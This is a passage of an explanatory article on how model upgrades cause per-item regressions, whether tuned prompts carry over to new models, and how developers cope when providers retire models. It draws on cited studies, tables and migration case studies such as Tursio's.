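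An upgrade can also change the cost of running an application, because providers charge by the token. On IFBench, the median request used 13% more tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, but the 95th percentile rose by 68%, from 3,339 tokens to 5,613. Xu and Wu cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher.

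### Why one run per item is not enough

If a model gets an item right half the time both before and after an upgrade, a tester who runs the item once on each version has a 25% chance of seeing a right answer followed by a wrong one. Fisher's test can't distinguish this result from a real regression, because one right and one wrong answer are equally likely to come in either order if the version makes no difference.

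More runs help, but even if the old version gets an item right every time and the new version gets it wrong every time, it takes four runs of each to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Three runs of each give a p-value of 10%, and four give 2.9%, before any correction for testing many items.

Xu and Wu checked this on their own data by picking one answer at random for each item and model. Across the nine rows of the table, 175 items went from right to wrong. In the full set of 50 runs, only 87 of these were reliably worse, while 26 were practically unchanged, 54 were inconclusive, and 8 were reliably better. The single runs also missed most of the 202 cases that had become reliably worse, with 105 showing no change and 10 appearing to have improved.

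The engineer can't reliably tell from a single run which emails the new version breaks. A single run over many items can still give a good estimate of the change in average accuracy, because luck on individual items largely cancels out.

With open models, the tester can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. One run then shows what the application will do, if the application uses the same setting. OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature on the three models that Xu and Wu tested, so testers have to repeat their runs on those models.

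### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a developer could tell which requests a new version would get wrong, the software could send them to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether signals from the models themselves can identify these requests. They studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They had the models always output the most probable token, so every answer was reproducible.

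Negative flips were common even when the new version was much more accurate overall. When Mistral went from version 0.2 to 0.3, its accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K rose by 12.7 points. But the new version failed 23.6% of the problems the old one had solved, or about 10% of all the problems.

Some of the signals come from a single version. The simplest is the new version's confidence in its answer. On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu also used the gap between the two highest-scoring options and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention. Other signals compare the two versions. One of these, likelihood drift, is the amount by which the new version finds its own answer more probable than the old version does:

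drift = (log P_new(y) − log P_old(y)) / T

Here y is the new version's answer and T is the number of tokens in it. If the new version gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the old version gives each 0.4, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. A high value means the update moved the model toward an answer it was previously unlikely to give. Sheng and Lu also compared the internal activations of the two versions and the probabilities each version gave to all likely next tokens.

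Confidence is easy to compute, so a signal is useful only if it improves on predictions made from confidence alone. Sheng and Lu fitted one statistical model that predicted negative flips from the new version's confidence, and another that used both confidence and the signal. They fitted both models on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every item had been tested. The signal's added value is the second model's gain in AUROC over the first when distinguishing negative flips from items that both versions answered correctly.

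The table shows this gain for likelihood drift on mathematics and programming tasks, with the lowest and highest results among the five updates.

| Task | AUROC with confidence alone | Change after adding drift | Updates where drift helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 2 of 5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 4 of 5 |
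| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-version signals rarely improved on it. Sheng and Lu suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, while a program can be fluent and still contain an error anywhere. That explanation is plausible but untested. The programming results are also uncertain, because each update produced only 10 to 40 negative flips on each set. Combining several cross-version signals seldom worked better than using the best one.

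The old version's low confidence, a sign that it may have been right by luck, predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84. On HumanEval, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, not far from chance. Many of the programs that the new version broke were therefore ones the old version had written as confidently as the rest. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that most regressions were on items with consistent answers.

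Sheng and Lu computed all of these scores only on items that the old version got right, but in a working application nobody knows which items those are. When they included every item, the AUROC for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from at least 0.82 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

The effect is even clearer for a signal that measures how much the probabilities of the answer options differ between the old and new versions. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on items that the old version got right. These high values mean little, because any change from a right answer is an error. On all items, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.77, since a changed answer may also be a correction.

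### Sending risky requests to the old version

Sheng and Lu then tried selective fallback, in which the software sends the riskiest requests to the old version. They let the software send 10% of requests there, so choosing requests at random would have caught about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and task | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a cross-version signal | Change in accuracy with the cross-version signal |
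|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Catching more flips doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, because the software also sends the old version some requests that only the new version would get right. On the Llama update, these gains and losses canceled out. On the Gemma update, the cross-version signal caught 5 of 17 negative flips, for a net gain of about three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would have to choose one on separate data and could well do worse.

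Selective fallback also requires a developer to keep the old version running, and a cross-version signal requires both versions to process each request. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't compute most of these signals, because they depend on probabilities and activations that providers don't expose. It would also lose the fallback when the provider retired the old version. Sheng and Lu left out models that reason before answering, so their results don't show how well the signals work on the models that most companies now rent.

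### Training a new version to keep its old successes

A provider can also try to prevent negative flips while training the new model. One approach is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs. Used on its own, distillation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right, and called this positive-congruent training. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

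penalty = λ × the sum over all training examples of (α + β × r) × D

D is the distance between the two models' outputs on an example, and r is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. The engineers choose α, β and λ. With α = 1 and β = 4, for instance, the same disagreement adds five times as much to the loss when the old model was right as when it was wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by training the same kind of image classifier twice. Ordinary retraining produced a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Focal distillation reduced it to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to the examples the old model got right reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%.

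An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models, did better still. When both the old and the new system were ensembles, the negative flip rate was 1.70% and the error rate fell to 25.98%. But the new ensemble had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, so running it would take far more computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into a single model reduced negative flips as well as an ensemble did, without the extra computation when running it.

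*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies compatibility training to language models. It considers a developer who has trained an adapter for an open model and has to train another when the base model changes. The method trains the new adapter further on the same examples. At tokens where the adapter's top choice is right, the training moves its probabilities toward the new model's. At other tokens, it moves them toward the old model's, because the old model may be right there. The developer needs the old model only during training.

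The best result was for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The negative flip rate fell from 10.27% to 6.10%, a reduction of 40%. Part of this reduction came from accuracy rising from 72.9% to 79.5%, because a model that makes fewer errors can introduce fewer new ones. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for this, fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth.

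Results were weaker when the new model was much better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, the method raised the negative flip rate on HellaSwag from 3.09% to 3.33%. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of GSM8K problems. Training its successor, Phi 1.5, to stay compatible with it lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% and hardly changed the negative flip rate, which was already low at 2%.

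Echterhoff and colleagues want to preserve more of the old model's behavior than Yan and colleagues do. They argue that if the new model can't answer correctly, it should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it. This makes sense for the shop if its staff know that the model always misreads one supplier's date format and correct for it. It makes less sense if nobody has noticed the mistake, since keeping it only makes it harder to find. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that preserving mistakes could pass the old model's biases on to the new one.

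Sheng and Lu cite another of these methods from 2026, margin-preserving training. A company that rents a model can't use any of them, because they all require control over training. A provider could, but it would have to decide whose successes to preserve, and it seldom has the right answers to its customers' requests. Whatever OpenAI does about compatibility, its upgrades still produced many negative flips in the 2026 results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

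## Whether tuned prompts carry over to other models

The shop's engineer may spend weeks tuning a prompt until it does much better than the shop's original one-line prompt. On another model, the tuned prompt may keep that advantage, lose it, or do worse than the original.

### What transfer studies measure

Suppose that on a new model the one-line prompt scores 70, the old tuned prompt scores 76, and a prompt tuned for the new model scores 80. Then:

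gain over the untuned prompt = 76 − 70 = 6

transfer gap = 80 − 76 = 4

share of the possible gain kept = 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

Most transfer studies report only the gain over an untuned prompt, not the regression or the transfer gap. A positive gain means the old prompt works better than a new one-line prompt, but the shop needs to know the transfer gap to decide whether to retune.

Most of these studies also move prompts between different companies' models, or between large and small models from one company. A retrained model is usually more like its predecessor than a competitor's model is, so prompts probably carry over to it better. Transfer between model families is therefore only indirect evidence about retraining.

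### Prompts that lost their advantage

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used GEPA to tune a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was ANLI, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They then gave each model the other ten models' prompts and compared its accuracy on 400 questions with its accuracy under the untuned prompt.

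Prompts tuned for one model and used on another lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points compared with the untuned prompt, or between five and six questions out of 400. The models still gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the questions. Tuning lasted only 20 rounds per model, and longer runs might have produced prompts that carried over better or worse.

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a transfer gap. The task was to separate overlapping conversations in a chat room. In an earlier study, prompts refined by hand had helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat older methods on this task. On Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, an adapted version of such a prompt averaged 57.5 over seven measures, compared with 68.7 for a prompt that a program tuned for Qwen.

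That shortfall of 11.2 points may partly reflect the difference between a person's search and a program's. Both figures are also the best test scores from several settings. The winning prompt differed mainly in how it laid out the chat messages, and tuning only the instructions did not always help. This fits Sclar and colleagues' earlier finding that a format's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another.

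Vera Zúñiga cites several similar results. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used the name "model drifting" for the problem that a prompt optimized for one model is not the best for another. Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that rankings of prompts agreed only weakly across models, with a Kendall's W of 0.238, where 1 means identical rankings. Voronov and colleagues reported the same year that the best prompt templates did not transfer even within one model family.

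A change in the ranking implies a transfer gap but doesn't show how large the gap is. If ten prompts all score within a point of one another, the shop loses almost nothing by keeping a prompt that now ranks tenth.

### A chess prompt that helped every other model

Tuned prompts transferred better in Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues' *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026). Each model received a chess position, a list of the legal moves and a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. The researchers ran six prompt optimizers on eight models and tested the results on 559 puzzles. For seven of the models, they took the prompt that had scored highest in a single run and gave it unchanged to the other seven. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did best with the original instruction, so it had no tuned prompt to transfer.

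Borrowed prompts raised accuracy compared with the untuned prompt in 31 of the 49 pairs of prompt and model, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. The models came from different families or were far apart in age and size, so none of the pairs closely resembles an ordinary model update.

A prompt tuned for a model called Jev 1.13 raised the accuracy of all seven other models by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points, or from about one extra puzzle to about 17. Another, tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, had helped its own model more than any other prompt did, but it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven others. Excluding the Jev prompt, accuracy improved in 24 of the remaining 42 pairs of prompt and model, not far above half.

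On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Jev prompt raised accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best of the six optimizers run directly on DeepSeek averaged 16.3%. So the optimizers had not found DeepSeek's best prompt, and a developer should try existing prompts before tuning one from scratch.

Lesort and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompts tuned on small models worked on larger ones, but prompts tuned on large models did not work on smaller ones. They also note that Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on a small model beat those from optimizers run directly on the larger model. In the chess results, this pattern appeared in only a few cases.

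### Prompts cut down for one model

A prompt can also become less portable when somebody shortens it to suit one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) started with a 1,749-character worked example that taught models to turn programming requests into logical expressions. A program deleted one piece at a time and restored it only if the model's expressions changed. On average, this removed 65% of the characters.

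The researchers shortened prompts separately for six open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, then tried each shortened prompt on the other five. They measured how closely the output matched the full prompt's output. This shows whether the shortened prompt still contained what another model needed, but it doesn't measure a transfer gap or a gain.

With the temperature at zero, 22 of the 30 pairs gave usable output, and their average match was 78.1%. Eight of those pairs matched perfectly. Alfageeh and colleagues call transfer the common case, which is fair, but the 78.1% leaves out the eight pairs that gave no usable output. Counting those as zero lowers the average to about 57%. At a temperature of 0.5, 28 pairs gave usable output, and the average with failures counted as zero is about 70%.

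The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst. At a temperature of zero, the program cut the prompt for Qwen-2.5-32b to about 63 tokens, and the result worked on none of the other models, including the larger Qwen-2.5-72b. At a temperature of 0.5, the program left about 97 tokens for the same model, and that version worked on all of the other five models, with an average match of 93.4%. The prompt for Google's Gemma 2, with about 90 tokens, averaged 96.7%.

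The study used one worked example and two test inquiries, so its percentages may not hold for other prompts. The mechanism is plausible, though: the program deletes a sentence when the model can infer its content without it, and another model may not make the same inference. If the shop trims its prompt to save money on tokens, it should keep the longer version for when the model changes.

### Closely related models

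*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that models from one family respond to prompts in similar ways. It describes a program trained to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a test of one such prompt on the smaller Flash-lite. On a set of bracket-matching problems, Flash-lite's accuracy rose from 42.5% with the untuned prompt to 47.5%, while Flash reached 91% with its tuned prompt. The paper suggests that the instructions contain general rules of logic rather than tricks for one model, but it calls the results preliminary because they cover one kind of problem and one family.

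Two of Chlenski and colleagues' 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1, are closer to being an old and a new version of the same model. For each ANLI question, the researchers measured how strongly a model favored one answer over another. Under the original prompt, the two models' scores agreed closely, with one model's scores accounting for 84% of the variation in the other's (r² = 0.84).

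The researchers then replaced the original prompt with others that GEPA had written and measured how much each score changed. The changes in one model were almost unrelated to those in the other, with an r² of at most 0.10. For the shop, this would mean that even if two models agree on nearly every email under the current prompt, an edit that fixes certain emails on one may do nothing for those emails on the other.

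That low figure may understate how similarly the two GPT models respond to prompt changes, because some of the data behind it is missing. OpenAI's service returns only the 19 most probable tokens, so the score for one of the answers is often unavailable. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the scores from such hosted models were missing, and the researchers filled them in with a low value. In an experiment on a different test, which deleted sentences from the input, a similar method lowered the median agreement between hosted models from 0.52 to 0.13.

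The more direct evidence about updates is still Ma and colleagues' work on toxic comments, but it used GPT-3.5 models that are several generations old. The field still lacks a simple experiment that tunes one prompt for a current model and another for its successor, then tests both prompts on both models.

### Worked examples and models that reason

A prompting technique can lose its value even when each model gets its own version of it. One of the oldest techniques is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. In the chess study, an optimizer called BootstrapFewShot did only this, using puzzles the model had already solved. The table shows how accuracy changed for each model that writes text, and how much text it produced per move under the original prompt.

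| Model | Tokens per move | Accuracy without examples | Change with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | +6.1 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | +0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | −0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | −8.5 |

The examples did the most harm to the two models that reason at length before they answer. This may be because an example that shows only an answer encourages a model to reason less, but the researchers didn't test that explanation, and two models are too few to establish a rule. None of the six optimizers produced a statistically significant gain on either model, so a developer who moves to a model that reasons may find that a heavily tuned prompt adds little.

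GPT-4o Mini, the oldest model in the table, didn't benefit from worked examples, while the much newer Flash Lite gained more than any other model. The results therefore don't show that worked examples are becoming useless over time, and developers have to test the technique on the model they plan to use.

### Personas, and what a model says it will do

Developers often give a model a role and principles as well as task instructions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether such text has the same effect on different models. They wrote a persona for a workplace assistant, with principles such as "Pressure is a signal, not a command", and added three memories of the assistant refusing to cut corners. They gave this text to three open models from different families, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

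In each test, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make in one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its decision. A separate model judged the replies. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests without the persona and memories, but kept the rules of the task in the prompt. They also repeated the runs on the same model to measure how much its behavior varied when nothing had changed.

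Across 5,760 runs, switching models changed behavior significantly in some cases but not in others. The persona and memories had a large positive effect on one model and almost none on the other two, so adding them changed which model complied most often. A developer who had tested the persona on the first model would have had good reason to keep it, but could not have relied on it to work on the others.

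All three models said they would comply fully, but their decisions under pressure differed. So if the shop asks a new model whether it will approve refunds on the thirtieth day, a confident yes is very weak evidence that it will. The engineer has to test the model on actual refund requests, including some from customers who argue.

### What might make a prompt portable

If prompts go out of date because they contain corrections for one model's habits, a prompt should carry over to other models better when more of it consists of facts about the task and a description of a good answer. Several results fit this hypothesis, but none of these studies tested it by transferring each part of a prompt separately.

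The chess prompts fit this explanation fairly well. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move or get the format wrong. An optimizer working on Jev could therefore improve the score only by giving better advice about chess. The optimizers that helped Flash Lite most all added worked examples, and the best of them produced prompts that were about 78% examples by length. But Jev was also one of the weakest models in the study, so the reason could instead be that prompts move more easily from weak models to strong ones.

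Tuned image prompts can also carry over to other models. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes a program that searches for a text prompt that will recreate a given picture. The program tuned its prompts on one image model, FLUX-2-Klein, and then used them unchanged on two others, SD3.5-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. On both, the tuned prompts kept their advantage over prompts that the program had not improved. A better description of a picture is information about the task, so it should help more than one image model.

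How a prompt stores information may also matter. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray, who upgraded an agent's model and compared four memory formats. Records with fixed fields carried over reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change. A note such as "usual problem, handle as before" leaves out a lot, and a new model may fill in the gaps differently.

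A prompt can carry over to other models even if it makes little sense to a person. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes strings of text, tuned on Vicuna, that were mostly unintelligible to people but produced the same kind of response as an ordinary prompt. When 100 of these strings were tried on other open and commercial models, more than half received the top rating from GPT-4 on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4 judged whether the response faithfully answered the original prompt. *DP-OPT* (2023), however, attributes the poor transfer of some machine-tuned prompts to their incoherence. It reports that prompts written by a small language model, Vicuna-7b, worked on the larger Llama-2-70b and on a closed OpenAI model.

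A prompt that looks like nonsense can still contain something that many models respond to, while an instruction that is clear to people, such as "be concise", can be wrong for the next model.

The shop could test the hypothesis on its own prompt. The engineer would write a second version containing only the refund policy and a description of a good reply, then run it and the original on both the old and new models. If the hypothesis is right, deleting the corrections should worsen the old model's replies more than the new model's. If both models' replies worsen equally, the corrections were more general than the engineer thought.

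## Keeping an application working when its model is retired

The provider will eventually stop running the model the shop wrote its refund prompt for. The shop has to move to another model by a fixed date, even if it doesn't want anything the new model offers.

### Snapshots, aliases and open weights

Pinning a snapshot protects the shop from unannounced changes, and following an alias saves it from having to change the model's name, but neither keeps a rented model available. After the retirement date, every request to the model fails. On Anthropic's own service, the request returns a 404 (not found) error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An alias keeps working only if the provider points it at a newer model. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns gives the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 the same shutdown date, December 11, 2026. Switching from the GPT-5 mini snapshot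 to its alias, which a developer asked about in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, isn't a safe way to migrate, because those two names also end on the same day.

Fine-tuned models shut down along with the model they are based on, and OpenAI's customers may not be able to fine-tune a replacement. OpenAI has not let new customers use its self-serve fine-tuning since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers who repaired a model by fine-tuning it would then need another way to repair its replacement.

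Developers who download an open-weight model can run the same weights with the same prompt for as long as they have suitable hardware. But they must do the provider's work themselves, including paying for graphics processors and finding bugs in the serving software. Renting an open model from a cloud company is a compromise. If the company drops the model, developers can look for another host or run the model themselves, and either way they can keep using the prompt with the weights it was tested on.

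Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but this doesn't help a customer who can't send requests to them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three months for image models and specialized variants, such as those for coding. Models with "preview" in their name may get only about two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest date on which a generally available Gemini model might shut down, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to *When the Model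 Retires* (Kim, 2026).

Both OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model that is about to be retired. But an email can easily go to the wrong person. Kim notes that the account may belong to a contractor, and found developers who learned of a retirement from a 404 error. Anthropic warns customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check which retirement dates apply there.

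A recommended replacement may not last long either. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers in *Deprecations* to replace several image models with gpt-image-2 by December 1. On November 10, it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down on February 10, 2027. A developer who switched on December 1 would have had about ten weeks before the next deadline.

### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI announced by email what Kim calls the largest set of retirements to date. *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, reproduces the email. OpenAI planned to retire one batch of models on July 23 and another on October 23. The October batch included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with fine-tuned versions of several models.

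Developers complained in the thread well before the date. One objected to losing fine-tuned models that users had spent a lot of time adjusting. Another pointed out that the email listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether the snapshot would be retired too.

By November 18, the October models had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so the shutdown apparently went ahead. There is little public evidence of how many applications broke. In the month after the shutdown, most of the active threads in the deprecations section of OpenAI's forum were about later retirements, and none has a title that plainly reports an outage caused by this one. That is only weak evidence that little broke, because a developer who sees a 404 error can usually work out the cause without asking a forum, and an abandoned application has no developer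 to post about it.

On October 14, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, half the minimum it promises for generally available models, and gave no reason in its list. By October 30, another dispute had begun, with complaints in a forum thread about a shutdown "without required notice".

### How late developers migrate

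Kim used GitHub commits to measure how developers responded to earlier retirements. A commit is a recorded change to a program's code, with a date and a short message from whoever made it. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 code collections between 2024 and September 2026.

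A program then matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down. Two people independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from the retired model. Others only updated a list of models, or moved an application to the retired model from an older one.

False matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so Kim had to correct for them. The correction raised the estimated share of migrations that came after the shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. An invented example gives the same shares. Suppose 280 of 1,000 matched commits came before the shutdown and 720 came after. If 45% of the early commits and 80% of the late ones are real migrations, that leaves 126 early and 576 late migrations, so the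 late share rises from 72% to 82%.

A late commit doesn't always mean there was an outage, since the readers classed only 40% of the real migrations after a shutdown as repairs of a working product. They classed 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure and 14% as tidying up. If those shares hold for the whole set, roughly a third of all migrations were repairs made after the model was shut down. Some of the other late commits may come from applications that nobody was using, or from developers who didn't mention what had gone wrong.

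Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones, and having been through a retirement before didn't help much either. In 85 code repositories that went through at least two retirements, the share of late migrations was 73% both for the first retirement and for subsequent ones, although fixes for the subsequent ones came sooner after the shutdown (a median of 22 days instead of 45). With so few cases, the study can rule out only a large drop in the share of late migrations.

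### Whether longer notice helps

Kim concludes that notice length is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. The table shows the share of late commits for each retirement, before the correction for false matches.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
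| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model to the individual commits:

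log(odds of a late migration) = a − b × log(days of notice)

The estimate of b is 1.36 with the correction for false matches and 1.52 without it. With b = 1.36, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by 2^(−1.36), or about 0.39.

Most of the apparent benefit of longer notice comes from one row, the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants that closed after a year's notice. The pooled late share is 86% for the five Anthropic retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice and 81%, hardly better, for the four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice. Developers had to rewrite code to leave the Assistants API, not just change a model's name, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged them to plan.

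The 14% late share is also probably too low, because the Assistants API closed on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end about a month later. Across all the retirements in the study, only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown. If that holds here, the late share will eventually be nearer 38%. That would still be much lower than for the other retirements, so a year's notice may well help. The study gives little reason to think that six months works much better than two.

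Developers don't seem to hurry to meet a deadline that might move. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026. From February through July, developers made a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week to replace the model, with no rush before either date. By contrast, in the week after Claude 3.5 Haiku shut down, commits to replace it rose to 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

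### What developers change, and what they don't test

Most migrations were small. In 94% of them, the developer edited source code and not only settings or documentation, which means the model's name was usually part of the code. About 93% simply replaced the name in place. The amount of work varied widely by type of application, as these medians show.

| Kind of application | Commits | Files changed | Lines added | After shutdown |
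|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Document search | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Developers with a fine-tuned model had the most to do because they had to repeat the fine-tuning on a new base model. But lines of code don't measure the time spent on testing, so a six-line migration could have taken an afternoon or a month.

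Other evidence suggests that switching models often took an afternoon. Only 8% of the commits changed prompts, and only 4.5% had a message that mentioned an evaluation or a regression test. Most developers apparently gave the new model the old prompt without testing it. Some may have tested it without saying so, and 11% did add a line of test code. A developer who changes the model name and checks a few replies is very unlikely to notice the regressions on individual items that an upgrade can cause.

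The readers found silent failures in 14 of 180 real migrations, or 8%. In these cases, the model had stopped responding, but the application's own code caught the error and returned what looked like a normal result. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A refund program written in the same way might send every customer a refusal, and the shop could take weeks to realize that no model had processed the emails.

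Changing the model's name sometimes wasn't enough, because a replacement may reject a setting that the old model accepted, such as a temperature or a limit on answer length. In total, 7.5% of commits mentioned changes to such settings.

Developers sometimes route their requests through an extra layer of software that makes it easier to switch models. Kim reports that such a layer makes the fix smaller but not earlier. The claim about timing is well supported, since 70% of migrations with an existing layer were late, compared with 72% without one. The medians don't show a smaller fix, as they are four files and 20 added lines with a layer, and two files and eight added lines without one. However, larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, so a raw comparison can't establish how the layer affects the size of the fix.

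Few developers left the provider that had retired their model. Of the migrations with a stated destination, 8% were to a different company, and in another 16% developers added a second provider.

These data come from public code and commit messages. The search missed developers who changed a model without naming the old one, companies that keep their code private, and applications that nobody repaired. The percentages therefore describe only public projects whose developers mentioned the retirement. Companies with paying customers may do better, and two have described their migrations in detail.

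### Tursio: two forced moves in a year

Tursio sells a program that lets people search business databases by asking questions in ordinary language. It built the program on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down this model in June 2025, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview too, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

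Tripathi and colleagues moved this search application to GPT-4.1 with its old prompts, and it passed 98% of its tests. With the same prompts, it had passed 100% on GPT-4-32k, and it passed 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. These small drops were enough to stop the company's automatic process for releasing software.

Many of the failures involved things the old prompts didn't specify. GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort the results by date when asked how something had changed "over time". Both newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as being about time, though it counts late payments or something similar. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the next program in the chain couldn't read.

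The old prompt for extracting search conditions was three short sentences followed by examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and what to write when there are no conditions, and it tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

Tursio rewrites the prompts for failed tests and reruns the tests until they all pass, so any migration that reaches the end will score 100%. That score shows only that the prompts could be repaired for those tests. A score on questions that nobody used during the rewriting would be more informative.

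Tursio built a second set of 110 questions, based on hundreds of real workloads, for use in later migrations. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and the hardest include some that failed in earlier model changes because they left something implicit. The company now tries a new model on this set, repairs the prompts using the provider's guide, and then runs its ordinary tests. If an ordinary test fails, it extends the set of questions and starts again. Its first migration took a couple of months, and it says the procedure has cut this to a couple of weeks. It will need the procedure again soon, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

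### Verint: choosing a replacement with an imperfect grader

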